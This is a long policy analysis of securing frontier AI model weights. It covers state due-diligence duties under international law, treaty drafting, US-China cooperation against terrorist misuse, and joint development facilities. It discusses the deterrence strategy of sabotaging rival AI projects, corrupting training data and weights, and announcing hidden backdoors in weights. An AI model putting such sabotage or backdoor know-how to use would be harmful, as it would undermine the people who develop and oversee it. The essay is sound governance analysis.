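The duty comes mainly from cases about other dangers. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States took its complaint to Canada, and the two countries set up a tribunal. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada had to ensure that the company followed a system of emission controls. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International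 Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the case as an early statement of due diligence.

The tribunal required clear and convincing proof of injury, and it awarded the United States nothing for October 1937 to October 1940 because it found no proof of damage in that period.

*The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), decided by the International Court of Justice, is closer to theft because the defendant, Albania, may not have done the damage itself. Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and 44 men died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and the Court did not decide that question. It held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania had known about the mines and warned nobody. The Court wrote that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts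 that violate other states' rights.

Most of the argument was about what Albania knew. The Court refused to infer knowledge merely from Albania's control of its waters. But a victim can't easily gather evidence inside another country, so the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the channel closely. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. In a test on a moonless night, experts at a lookout post could see and hear a blacked-out boat.

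In 2010 the same court applied due diligence to the regulation of companies, in a case about two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. The Court held that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise private operators. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify a joint river commission before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved a breach of the duty to prevent pollution. A treaty between the two countries set out these duties, though the Court traced the underlying principle to Corfu Channel.

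The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, put the principle into general terms in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles cover a small chance of disaster as well as a large chance of lesser harm, so they fit the kind of risk that frontier models pose. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but lawyers cite them as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding.

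The most recent authority is the Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread". A state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit private companies' emissions. States must take more care when harm is more likely or more serious, and the Court called the standard for climate change "stringent". Advisory opinions aren't binding, but governments and courts take them seriously. If judges applied this reasoning to AI, they would expect more of a state hosting a model that could help design a biological weapon than of one hosting a chatbot that couldn't.

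### Knowledge, capacity and conduct

Besson's *Due diligence in international law* (2023) lists the factors that determine how much a state must do, including what it knew about the risk, whether it could act, how much it controlled the source of the danger, and how likely and severe the harm was.

No government can now plausibly claim ignorance of the general risk to model weights, since Anthropic has published its view that no frontier developer can protect its weights against states. Knowing that a particular company has a security gap is different. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, notes that the law has historically considered the vigilance expected of good government, not only whether the state had actual notice. He adds that better technology raises the standard for what a state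 should know.

States differ in their capacity to prevent leaks. The US government can license, inspect or shut down a developer on its soil. A small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre may have few experts who could tell whether the weights are secure. Oyarzábal thinks the legal standard should take each state's ability into account but not depend on it entirely.

The last element is the state's conduct. According to UNIDIR, Article 3 requires a state to use its best efforts to minimise risk, but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. A theft therefore does not prove that the state breached its duty, and it could be in breach even if nothing was stolen. However, another state that has suffered no harm has little reason to bring a claim.

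### Whether the duty covers computer files

The Commission's articles apply to activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences". A chemical plant clearly qualifies. Storing model weights does not look hazardous in that sense, even if someone could later use them to cut off a city's electricity. The victim could argue that a blackout is a physical consequence, but a sceptical judge might answer that the articles concern smoke, floods and radiation, where the activity itself sends something across the border.

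Rules for cyberspace avoid that problem but have others. The best-known statement of them is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. It is not an official text, and *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2018), a summary of the book, identifies important points on which the experts disagreed. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that violate another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences. Under Rule 7, the state must take all feasible measures to end such operations. But the experts rejected a general duty to take preventive measures, so the manual would not require a government to make its companies improve their security in advance.

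The rule is also hard to apply to stolen weights. When criminals break into a laboratory, their target is the laboratory's own country. If they then use the stolen model to attack a third country from somewhere else, they aren't using the territory of the laboratory's country. The rule would apply more naturally if they ran the model on rented computers in the country they stole it from. Luo (2026) suggests how a state might act in such cases, arguing that due diligence can provide the "legal structure" and compute governance the "operational tools" for managing the risk of hostile AI operations that fall short of force. Requiring data centres to identify their customers is one such tool.

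States disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, but called this a voluntary norm. Its successor added in 2021 that the norm applies only if a state is aware of the act or has received notice in good faith, and that a state need not monitor everything on its networks. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a guide from the same NATO centre, lists Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada among the states that treat due diligence in cyberspace as non-binding. At least thirteen others, including France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, have indicated that they consider it binding.

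Israel has warned against applying the rule from environmental law to cyberspace. It argues that a government usually controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, whereas most of cyberspace is in private hands. This is a reasonable objection to holding a state responsible for every hijacked laptop, but it applies less to a frontier developer, a known company with large data centres that a government can regulate much as it regulates a smelter.

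McDonald (2019), writing as a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, raised the more basic objection that a duty of due diligence exists only as part of some specific rule, which a claimant must identify first. Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, reports that scholars have moved towards treating due diligence as a standard attached to other duties. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, argue that a patchwork of existing duties already requires states to take care, even if those states have not accepted a special cyber rule.

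Human rights law might supply one of those duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the duty to protect life covers threats that arise in one state and appear in another, including threats from AI development. It relies partly on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has held that states can be responsible for serious environmental damage to people abroad. The argument is weakest against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. China has never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has long denied that the treaty applies outside its territory.

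The law may become clearer, as the International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme in 2025. Ridings, who leads the work, delivered a first report in 2026, but the Commission's page, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), still lists the outcome as work in progress. For now, a Just Security article is about right in stating that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over the AI agents they allow companies to develop.

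### A company that ignored its warnings

Suppose a security firm tells a frontier developer in March that an old administrator account can copy the weights of its best model without anyone else's approval. The firm repeats the warning in June, but the developer does nothing because the repair would delay a release. In September a criminal group uses the account to take the weights. In November the group uses the model to attack another country's electricity grid, and patients die when hospitals lose power.

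The victim state wants compensation from the developer's home state. A private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's, so the victim state can't rely on the developer's carelessness alone. It must identify something the government itself failed to do. The outcome would depend on what the government had done by September.

| What the home government had done | Strength of the claim that it breached its duty |
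|---|---|
| Passed no security law, although it knew what frontier models could do | Strong, because it could have regulated the developer and chose not to |
| Passed a law but never checked whether developers followed it | Fairly strong, because a state must also enforce its rules |
| Inspected the developer in June, but the developer hid the warnings | Weak, because the government had made a reasonable effort to find out |
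| Learned of the warnings in late August and ordered an immediate repair, but the thieves struck first | Very weak, because due diligence doesn't guarantee success |

Even the strong claims assume that a court would extend the duty to weights at all.

A government that requires security reports learns about more weaknesses and might later have to explain each one. If courts considered only what a state actually knew, the safest policy would be to ask developers nothing. Judging a state by what it *ought* to have known removes much of the advantage of not asking, which is a good reason for the Commission to spell out this standard.

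The repair was the developer's job under domestic law, and the home state might also raise this as a defense, but it doesn't settle the international claim. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the tribunal held Canada responsible for damage from a smelter that Canada didn't own.

### The thief in between

Causation is the hardest part of the claim. The home state neglected its regulation and the developer neglected an account, but the criminals' decisions to steal the model and then attack the grid look like the real cause of the deaths.

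A claim against a state doesn't automatically fail because a criminal intervened. The Court held Albania responsible for mines that it had not been shown to have laid. As UNIDIR recounts, the Court also held Iran responsible for failing to protect the US embassy in Tehran from attackers who were not acting for the state, because Iran knew of the danger and was able to act. In its commentary on a separate set of articles about state responsibility, the International Law Commission concluded that a state does not normally owe less because someone else also contributed to the injury.

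But those cases had much shorter causal chains. Albania's lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, so a warning could have saved them. A government that fails to inspect a laboratory in June does not know which country criminals might attack in November. The success of an attack also depends on the criminals' skill, the grid's defences and the model's usefulness.

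A state can owe compensation only if there is a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between its wrongful act and the injury, as CMS's *ICJ issues Landmark Advisory Opinion on State Obligations regarding Climate Change* notes. This test can be hard to meet. In 2007, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation for that failure because it could not conclude with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the killings by doing its duty.

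The victim of the grid attack would face the same difficulty. Suppose investigators find that the group made 20 serious attacks in the year before the theft and 60 in the year after. If nothing else changed, the stolen model accounts for 40 of the 60, so there is about a two in three chance that it made any one attack possible. That might persuade some domestic courts, which often ask only whether something is more likely than not, but it is probably not enough to show that the grid attack would not have happened without the stolen model. The home state would also argue that the group could have used an open-weight model, perhaps with less success.

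Linking the attack to the stolen copy may be difficult, because an attacker need not leave the model behind. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, sees the complexity of machine-learning systems as a new legal challenge for states. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that scholars have paid far more attention to preventing AI harm than to compensation and liability afterwards, especially when the harm crosses borders. In the grid case, for example, a court might well declare that the home state broke the law and still award nothing for the deaths.

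A victim state would first need a court that could hear its claim. The International Court of Justice cannot hear a case without some form of consent from the states involved, and all three of the older cases reached judges through agreements between the parties. Without a court, the victim could still demand negotiations or take lawful countermeasures, such as suspending some of its own obligations towards the home state. A small country might hesitate to try that against the United States or China.

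### Duties written for dangerous materials

For weapons materials, states have relied on a specific rule instead of this general duty. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every UN member to take "appropriate effective measures to account for and secure" materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must also maintain physical protection, border controls and export controls. The resolution binds all members without ratification because the Council adopted it under its powers to deal with threats to peace.

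The resolution avoids most of the problems in the grid case. A state that leaves a store of dangerous pathogens unlocked is in breach even if nobody takes anything, and nobody has to prove that a theft caused an attack. Its weakness is that it doesn't define "appropriate effective". A committee reviews states' reports and helps to arrange assistance, but it can't punish them.

The resolution might already cover some model weights, but this is uncertain. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design or produce the weapons. If a government put a model on its export control list because it could help someone design a pathogen, the wording might fit. This reading would have surprised the Council in 2004, and it is unclear whether one country's list would create duties for others. Few governments are likely to accept that they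 took on such a duty without realizing it. A new resolution that named model weights would be much clearer, if the permanent members could agree on one.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a closer model for a treaty. As amended, it requires each party to establish and maintain a regime to protect nuclear material and facilities used for peaceful purposes under its jurisdiction. The regime includes a law, a competent authority, and a system of licences and inspections. Licence holders are primarily responsible for protecting the material and facilities, but the state is entirely responsible for the regime as a whole.

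This division of responsibility would suit frontier AI because private companies hold nearly all the weights. A developer would run its own security, and its government would answer to the other parties for setting and enforcing the rules. Other parts of the convention would transfer less well. For example, it aims to have stolen material recovered quickly, but recovering one copy of a file is no use if the thief has another.

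### When a company publishes its weights

The general duty covers harm that a state allows from its territory, with or without a theft. A state could in principle also breach it by allowing a company to publish weights. The state's knowledge would be easier to prove than in the grid case, because the release would be public.

An ordinary release of an open model is almost certainly lawful today. Customary law depends on what states do and believe they must do, and many governments support open models, as the APEC statement shows. Under the Commission's articles, states should also weigh an activity's benefits against its risks when they negotiate over preventive measures, and open models clearly benefit researchers and small companies. A claimant would again have to show that a particular user caused the harm with that model.

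The position might change for an exceptionally dangerous model. Suppose a government's own testers found that a model gave untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the government let the developer publish it anyway. The risk would be specific, severe and known, and a simple order would have prevented the release. A later victim might still struggle to prove causation, but the government would find it hard to argue that it had taken all appropriate measures. If the state owned the developer and ordered the release, the release could count as the state's own act.

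### What a treaty clause would add

A treaty could close several of these gaps in a few sentences. A clause might read:

> Each party shall ensure that everyone who holds unpublished frontier weights within its jurisdiction or control applies the measures in the annex, and shall inspect their compliance at least once a year. A party that fails to do so breaches this article whether or not anyone steals the weights or suffers harm. A third person's crime does not excuse the breach.

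Annual inspections require a government to find out how well companies protect their weights, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. The annex lists specific measures, which avoids an argument about what is "appropriate". The pulp mills case provides some precedent for tying the legal duty to technical measures. The treaty in that case required each state to follow international technical guidance where relevant, and the Court used that wording to interpret each state's duty of due diligence. Under the clause, it also doesn't matter whether storing a file has physical consequences.

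The most useful feature of this duty is that other parties could complain before a theft, using only evidence that the state had not enforced the annex. They would not have to wait until criminals caused a blackout and then work out how.

The last sentence of the clause would prevent a state from denying a breach by blaming the thief, but it would not establish that the breach caused a particular injury. Drafters who wanted compensation as well would need a separate rule. Nuclear law has such a rule. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention, the operator of a nuclear installation can be liable for damage from stolen material without proof of fault, and victims may have up to twenty years from the theft to claim. This works partly because investigators can often trace nuclear material to its source. Tracing a cyberattack to one set of stolen weights would usually be harder.

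The sample should define "jurisdiction or control" more precisely. An American developer may keep a copy of its weights in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati government can inspect the building, while the US government has more influence over which of the developer's employees can copy the files. If both states owe the whole duty, each may assume that the other is checking. A better clause would make the host state responsible for the site and the developer's home state responsible for access by its staff.

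Governments might also argue that a specific clause replaces the general duty, so that a state following a weak annex would have no further obligation. As Foster explains, the Court rejected a similar argument about the climate treaties and held that customary law continued to apply alongside them. An AI treaty could avoid the dispute by stating that the annex is a minimum and that a government that learns of a serious weakness must act on it, even if the annex doesn't mention it.

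## Keeping weights from terrorists as common ground between rivals

Governments rarely accept new duties and inspections unless they gain something from them. Allies have obvious reasons to guard each other's secrets, but the United States and China are competing to build the best models, and each accuses the other of hostile cyber activity. They might still agree to protect model weights because neither wants terrorists to obtain a dangerous model.

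Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument in detail in *Superintelligence Strategy*. When they wrote it, Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Their plan doesn't require rival states to trust each other or to stop developing AI.

### Why threats work on states but not on terrorists

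A state that tried to dominate its rivals through superintelligence would need huge data centres, which those rivals could hack or bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat will discourage any state from trying. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists because sabotaging an AI project is easier than protecting one.

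Terrorists are less predictable than states and have much less to lose. A small group has no large data centre to threaten, and some groups would welcome a catastrophe. States therefore have to limit what terrorists can do. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking AI chips, protecting weights and research secrets, and building safeguards into the models the public uses.

China and the United States would also each gain if the other's laboratories kept their weights from terrorists. A pathogen wouldn't stay in the country where someone released it, and criminals could use weights stolen in California against a hospital in Shanghai.

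The argument holds only if dangerous models help attackers more than defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is true of biology, where cures take much longer to develop than new pathogens take to spread, and of power and water systems, which may run unpatched software for years. If defenders had the advantage, states would do better to share the models widely.

### A lower target for security

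Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that developers could secure their models against a superpower. They say closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme focus. At most US AI companies, they write, Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the research staff, and many of their colleagues could not easily get a security clearance either. A company would have to remove these people and move the rest to an isolated site, which would drive talent abroad. They also fear these measures would make sabotage by rivals more likely.

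Their target is security that can stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideological insiders, such as employees who think everyone should have the weights. This is close to RAND's SL3. Most of the measures they suggest are conventional, including limits on who can access the weights, insider threat programmes, and government help with vetting staff. Less conventionally, they suggest that developers announce they have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not this is true, so that a thief could not trust a stolen model.

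They also argue that theft by a rival superpower does less damage than a public leak. A superpower can build powerful models of its own and has much to lose from a catastrophe, whereas a public leak gives the weights to everyone permanently.

Hendrycks and colleagues are right that developers can't keep out a determined superpower today, but that doesn't justify SL3 as the long-term goal. Anthropic's policy recommends a higher level for the most dangerous models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy as requiring developers to safeguard weights "like classified intelligence", which governments try to protect from foreign spies as well as terrorists.

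Even the lower target would require developers to improve, since Anthropic does not yet claim to stop sophisticated insiders or the best-resourced non-state groups.

### A ban on publishing expert virologists

Since security cannot stop a developer from publishing its own model, Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international "red line" under which states would prohibit the release of weights for models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. Companies could still offer such a model over the internet, but only verified researchers could use its full biological abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues single out virology because pathogens copy themselves, so a small release of one can grow into a pandemic.

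It may already be too late to ban the release of weights that could help terrorists make bioweapons. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models without bioweapons safeguards had outperformed experts on numerous virology tests. In a 2026 Wire China article on US-Chinese cooperation, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote that open-weight models have consistently trailed closed ones by only a few months. Models that can match experts on those tests may therefore be public by now, and a ban could not recall them.

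Negotiators could base the threshold on practical help instead of test scores, for example by asking whether a model enables untrained people to complete difficult laboratory work. They would also have to test what a model can do after inexpensive further training. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that someone could fine-tune an open model on virology papers, so a model might be below the threshold at release and exceed it a week later.

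Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for the ban. The convention shows that rivals can agree to renounce a technology, but it is a poor guide to enforcement because it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. Hendrycks and colleagues classify it as a "low control" approach and recommend something closer to the IAEA or the body that inspects for chemical weapons.

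### Secure enough for terrorists, open enough for saboteurs

The two halves of the strategy are in tension, as Barnett and Scher noted. Deterrence works only if rivals can find out about a dangerous project and disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that spying on most AI companies takes only a zero-day in Slack, the office messaging service, or in an iPhone. They want states to improve their ability to corrupt a rival's training data and weights. They also favour formal understandings not to fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable.

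Letting spies in makes proliferation more likely. An intruder who can corrupt a file of weights can often copy it too, and the paper's example of an escalation ladder lists stealing weights alongside covert attacks on training runs. The copy then sits on an intelligence agency's computers, where terrorists or a disloyal employee might steal it.

A defence can stop terrorists while letting leading intelligence agencies through only if the agencies are better at hacking. Suppose, on a made-up scale, that terrorists have a hacking skill of 40 and the agencies have 80. A defence rated 60 would stop only the terrorists. If AI tools then add 30 points to the terrorists' skill but only 10 to that of the agencies, which already employed experts, the scores become 70 and 90. The old defence now stops neither, and the range that would stop only the terrorists has shrunk from 40 points to 20. If the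 terrorists caught up completely, any defence that stopped them would also stop the agencies.

A middle level can therefore survive if AI helps everyone equally and developers keep improving their defences, but not if AI helps weak attackers much more than strong ones.

Evidence from 2026 shows that attackers are improving, but it doesn't measure that gap. Loke and Casper point to the serious cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos and note that a US executive order in June anticipated the spread of similar capabilities. Since open models are only months behind, terrorists may soon have hacking tools that a leading company recently thought too dangerous for general use. In August, Anthropic also warned about attackers outpacing defences.

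States are getting stronger as well. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that government analysts have documented hostile states using frontier models to automate cyberattacks. Intelligence agencies also have advantages that software cannot supply, such as the ability to plant employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and put legal pressure on companies at home.

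AI will probably narrow the gap between terrorists and states more in remote hacking than in bribery or infiltration. To keep out terrorists who have Mythos-like tools, a laboratory might need network defences close to SL4, which would also stop many state hackers. Treaty drafters should not rely on any fixed level of security to keep terrorists out permanently while still letting states in.

A developer could guard its weights as tightly as possible and still be vulnerable to sabotage, because rivals can disable a project without access to its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues list attacks on cooling systems and power plants among the options, and say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles.

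Under this solution, a state that cannot quietly corrupt a training run may turn to something more violent, and it would also learn less from spying. The strategy includes a possible substitute, in which states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. If such inspections worked, rivals could see enough of each other's projects without relying on weak security.

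### Paying to secure a rival's weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that bitter adversaries have cooperated on dangerous materials before, out of self-preservation. Their main example is the Nunn–Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left behind poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons. The US Congress initially authorised up to $400 million from the defence budget for the programme, which helped deactivate more than 7,500 strategic warheads over the next two decades. American money also paid for better fences, locks and record-keeping at Russian nuclear sites.

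During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even while aiming thousands of missiles at each other. Both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Both countries and others applied pressure, and no test took place.

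Nunn–Lugar depended on unusual conditions. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and could not guard everything it had inherited. As it recovered and relations soured, it let the programme's main agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work on securing nuclear material the following year. China has no comparable need for American money, and its developers compete with American ones.

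Better locks on Russian uranium also did little harm to American interests, because the United States had no plans to steal the uranium. Better security at a Chinese laboratory, however, would keep out American spies as well as terrorists. A government helping a rival improve its security would have to decide whether denying weights to terrorists was worth the intelligence it might lose.

The most relevant precedent is less encouraging. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories exchanged techniques for guarding and counting nuclear material, and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The exchange stopped after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

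Governments could publish good methods for protecting weights, a more modest form of help that might withstand such accusations. A rival could adopt these methods without letting anyone into its laboratories. RAND's catalogue and the draft standard for SL5 are already public. US officials took a similar approach in the 1960s, when they spoke publicly about the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would fit locks like them.

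Hendrycks and colleagues draw a lesson mostly about hardware. They hope that if the United States treats advanced chips like fissile material, China may do the same. They also suggest firmware that would switch off a chip in the wrong country. China may see this firmware as a threat, since a Fudan University commentary on the May 2026 summit describes Chinese concerns about tampering and backdoors in connection with US chip sales.

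### What Washington and Beijing have said

The idea of common ground against terrorists entered official diplomacy in May 2026, when President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. Semafor quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as wanting "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

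"Get a hold of" could mean either obtaining stolen weights or accessing a model over the internet. Loke and Casper add that US media listed non-state actors' misuse of open-source tools among the summit's scheduled topics, though neither government had confirmed this.

Later announcements were broader, with less about terrorists. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Bessent expected talks in September to cover both open- and closed-weight models. Trump and Xi met again in Washington that month. According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, China said in its account of the meeting that the countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", while the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents.

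Lonergan notes that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification. She considers them confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. On that view, they could help a government warn its rival about a theft, but they don't require either side to prevent one.

Before the third meeting, held in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The article mentions no agreement on terrorists or weights. Bessent also said that American laboratories had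 to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Six months of summits have produced a dialogue, a planned alert channel and a principle about military AI. Neither government appears to have published the protocol that Bessent described in May.

Experts were more optimistic. The article that GCSP republished argues that the major powers are converging on four extreme risks: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control over AI. It says that almost no government disputes the danger of a model helping a terrorist design a pathogen. Its evidence comes from laws, draft bills and company frameworks in countries as different as China, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. These texts are good evidence that governments worry about the same things, but most of them regulate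 developers at home and don't create obligations between states.

Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, has suggested organising the US-Chinese dialogue around three kinds of risk, including misuse by non-state actors. Brookings and the same centre have run an unofficial dialogue on AI since 2019, and its American and Chinese members have written essays on whether their governments could coordinate against such misuse and whether two countries would be enough. They might not be enough, because data centres elsewhere may hold copies of frontier weights.

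Domestic politics could limit what either side will share. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former officials' view that the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win over American sceptics, some of whom told Semafor that a dialogue could backfire. But Chinese officials can read it too, and they have little reason to reveal their laboratories' weaknesses to a government that is looking for them.

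### China's open models

China's strong open-weight models may reduce the value of an agreement to guard closed weights. If open models are six months behind, stopping terrorists from stealing a closed model may only make them wait six months for an open one that is as good. Security against terrorists has a lasting benefit only if states also limit which weights developers may publish.

China may also have more to lose from such limits. Loke and Casper say Chinese policymakers see open models as a way to modernise industry and reduce the effect of US export controls. Chinese companies account for 41% of the models that users download from Hugging Face, the largest Western platform for open models. Beijing could easily suspect that a red line was an attempt to hold back its most successful AI exports.

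Loke and Casper reply that both governments want open models to flourish and that a disaster would turn the public against those models. A Chinese government-affiliated think tank has already tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks, and a US government centre has tested DeepSeek's models. The two countries also backed open models with strong security in the APEC statement. A narrow ban on releasing models with expert virology skills would not affect most open models.

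Loke and Casper add that open models suit rivals who distrust each other, because anyone can download the weights and check whether they meet a standard. These checks would expose a breach of the red line, but only after the dangerous weights had spread. An agreement would therefore need tests before release. Each government could run them on its own developers' models, using methods both had accepted. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group, which could draft shared standards for high-risk models.

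### How much a stolen model would help

Some researchers doubt that a model would give terrorists much practical help. A model's good answers on a virology test don't prove that someone using it could grow a virus. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams with a language model did not write significantly better plans for a biological attack than teams with only the internet. The models used are now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

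Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They argue that AI could help a similar group do far more harm. The cult's history partly supports this. It also tried to use anthrax in 1993, but it spread a vaccine strain that made nobody ill. An expert adviser might have spotted that mistake, but advice alone can't replace equipment or practical skill.

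States don't have to settle this dispute before they cooperate. If access to a dangerous model raised the yearly chance of a successful biological attack from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, and such an attack would kill a million people, the expected toll would rise by 1,000 deaths a year. Many governments would pay for considerable security to avoid that, even though an attack in any given year would remain unlikely.

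The uncertainty matters more for the details of an agreement. A state that thinks the added risk is tiny will accept basic security but may refuse to limit profitable releases. The risk of cyberattacks might be an easier place to begin, because testers can measure a model's hacking skill against real software without building a weapon.

### When the likely thieves are at the table

An agreement against theft would require the United States and China each to cooperate with a country it regards as a leading threat. According to the Fudan University commentary, a White House memorandum before the May summit alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly based in China, to distil American models. In Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), a Chinese spokesman called US accusations about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless".

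China has complaints of its own. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), a spokeswoman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. She was responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to search China's power grids and sensitive networks for flaws.

These accusations don't remove the shared interest, because even a state that steals weights for itself has good reason to keep them from terrorists. The Soviet Union stole American bomb designs in the 1940s, yet it helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty two decades later. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the accusations of AI theft.

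A ban on spying between rivals would have little credibility, but each state could promise never to pass frontier weights to non-state groups. This would extend to AI the kind of duty that Resolution 1540 already imposes for weapons materials. Each state could also promise to protect all copies under its control, however it obtained them. Intelligence agencies would then have to guard stolen weights as carefully as a developer guards its own, and no government would have to admit to a theft. The other side could not check whether copies that officially did not exist were protected, so it would have to rely on the thief's own fear of losing them.

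## Joint facilities for holding or developing frontier models

Frontier weights are hard to guard when several companies, their cloud hosts and their testers all hold copies. Under some proposals, states would develop or store models together so that there are fewer places to guard.

### Fewer sites and a richer target

Suppose five developers hold comparable models, and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen that year is about 41%. A single joint site would lower this risk if its own chance of theft were below 41%. It should also be easier to defend than an ordinary company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that preventing theft by motivated states may be impossible without government assistance, which a joint site would have from the start.

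One drawback of a joint facility is that thieves who once divided their efforts among five companies would all target it, and a successful theft would get them the best model that any member could build. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, add that data centres are easy for hostile states to identify and attack, and that the incentive to attack them will grow if they become important to national power.

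The arithmetic also assumes that the five old sites close. Most of the proposals would begin with the joint project running alongside them, which adds a sixth target. If it is no safer than the others, the total risk rises to about 47%.

### A single multinational developer

One exception is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would have a monopoly. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that members ban everyone else from training models above a compute threshold, and suggest 10^24 FLOP. The consortium would keep its weights in one facility, on systems with no connection to outside networks. Members would share the scientific and economic benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis do not mention any right for members to copy the weights, but they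 expect members eventually to deploy systems that the consortium considers safe.

Staff would undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", work in separate compartments and risk prison for disclosing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that including many nationalities may conflict with security, so they argue that many countries should join the ban but few should take part in the most advanced research. *Taking control* (2023), which develops the same plan, adds regular testing for vulnerabilities.

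MAGIC would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, so neither the United States nor China would control the building. But a small host country would then have to keep out the intelligence services of MAGIC's most powerful members.

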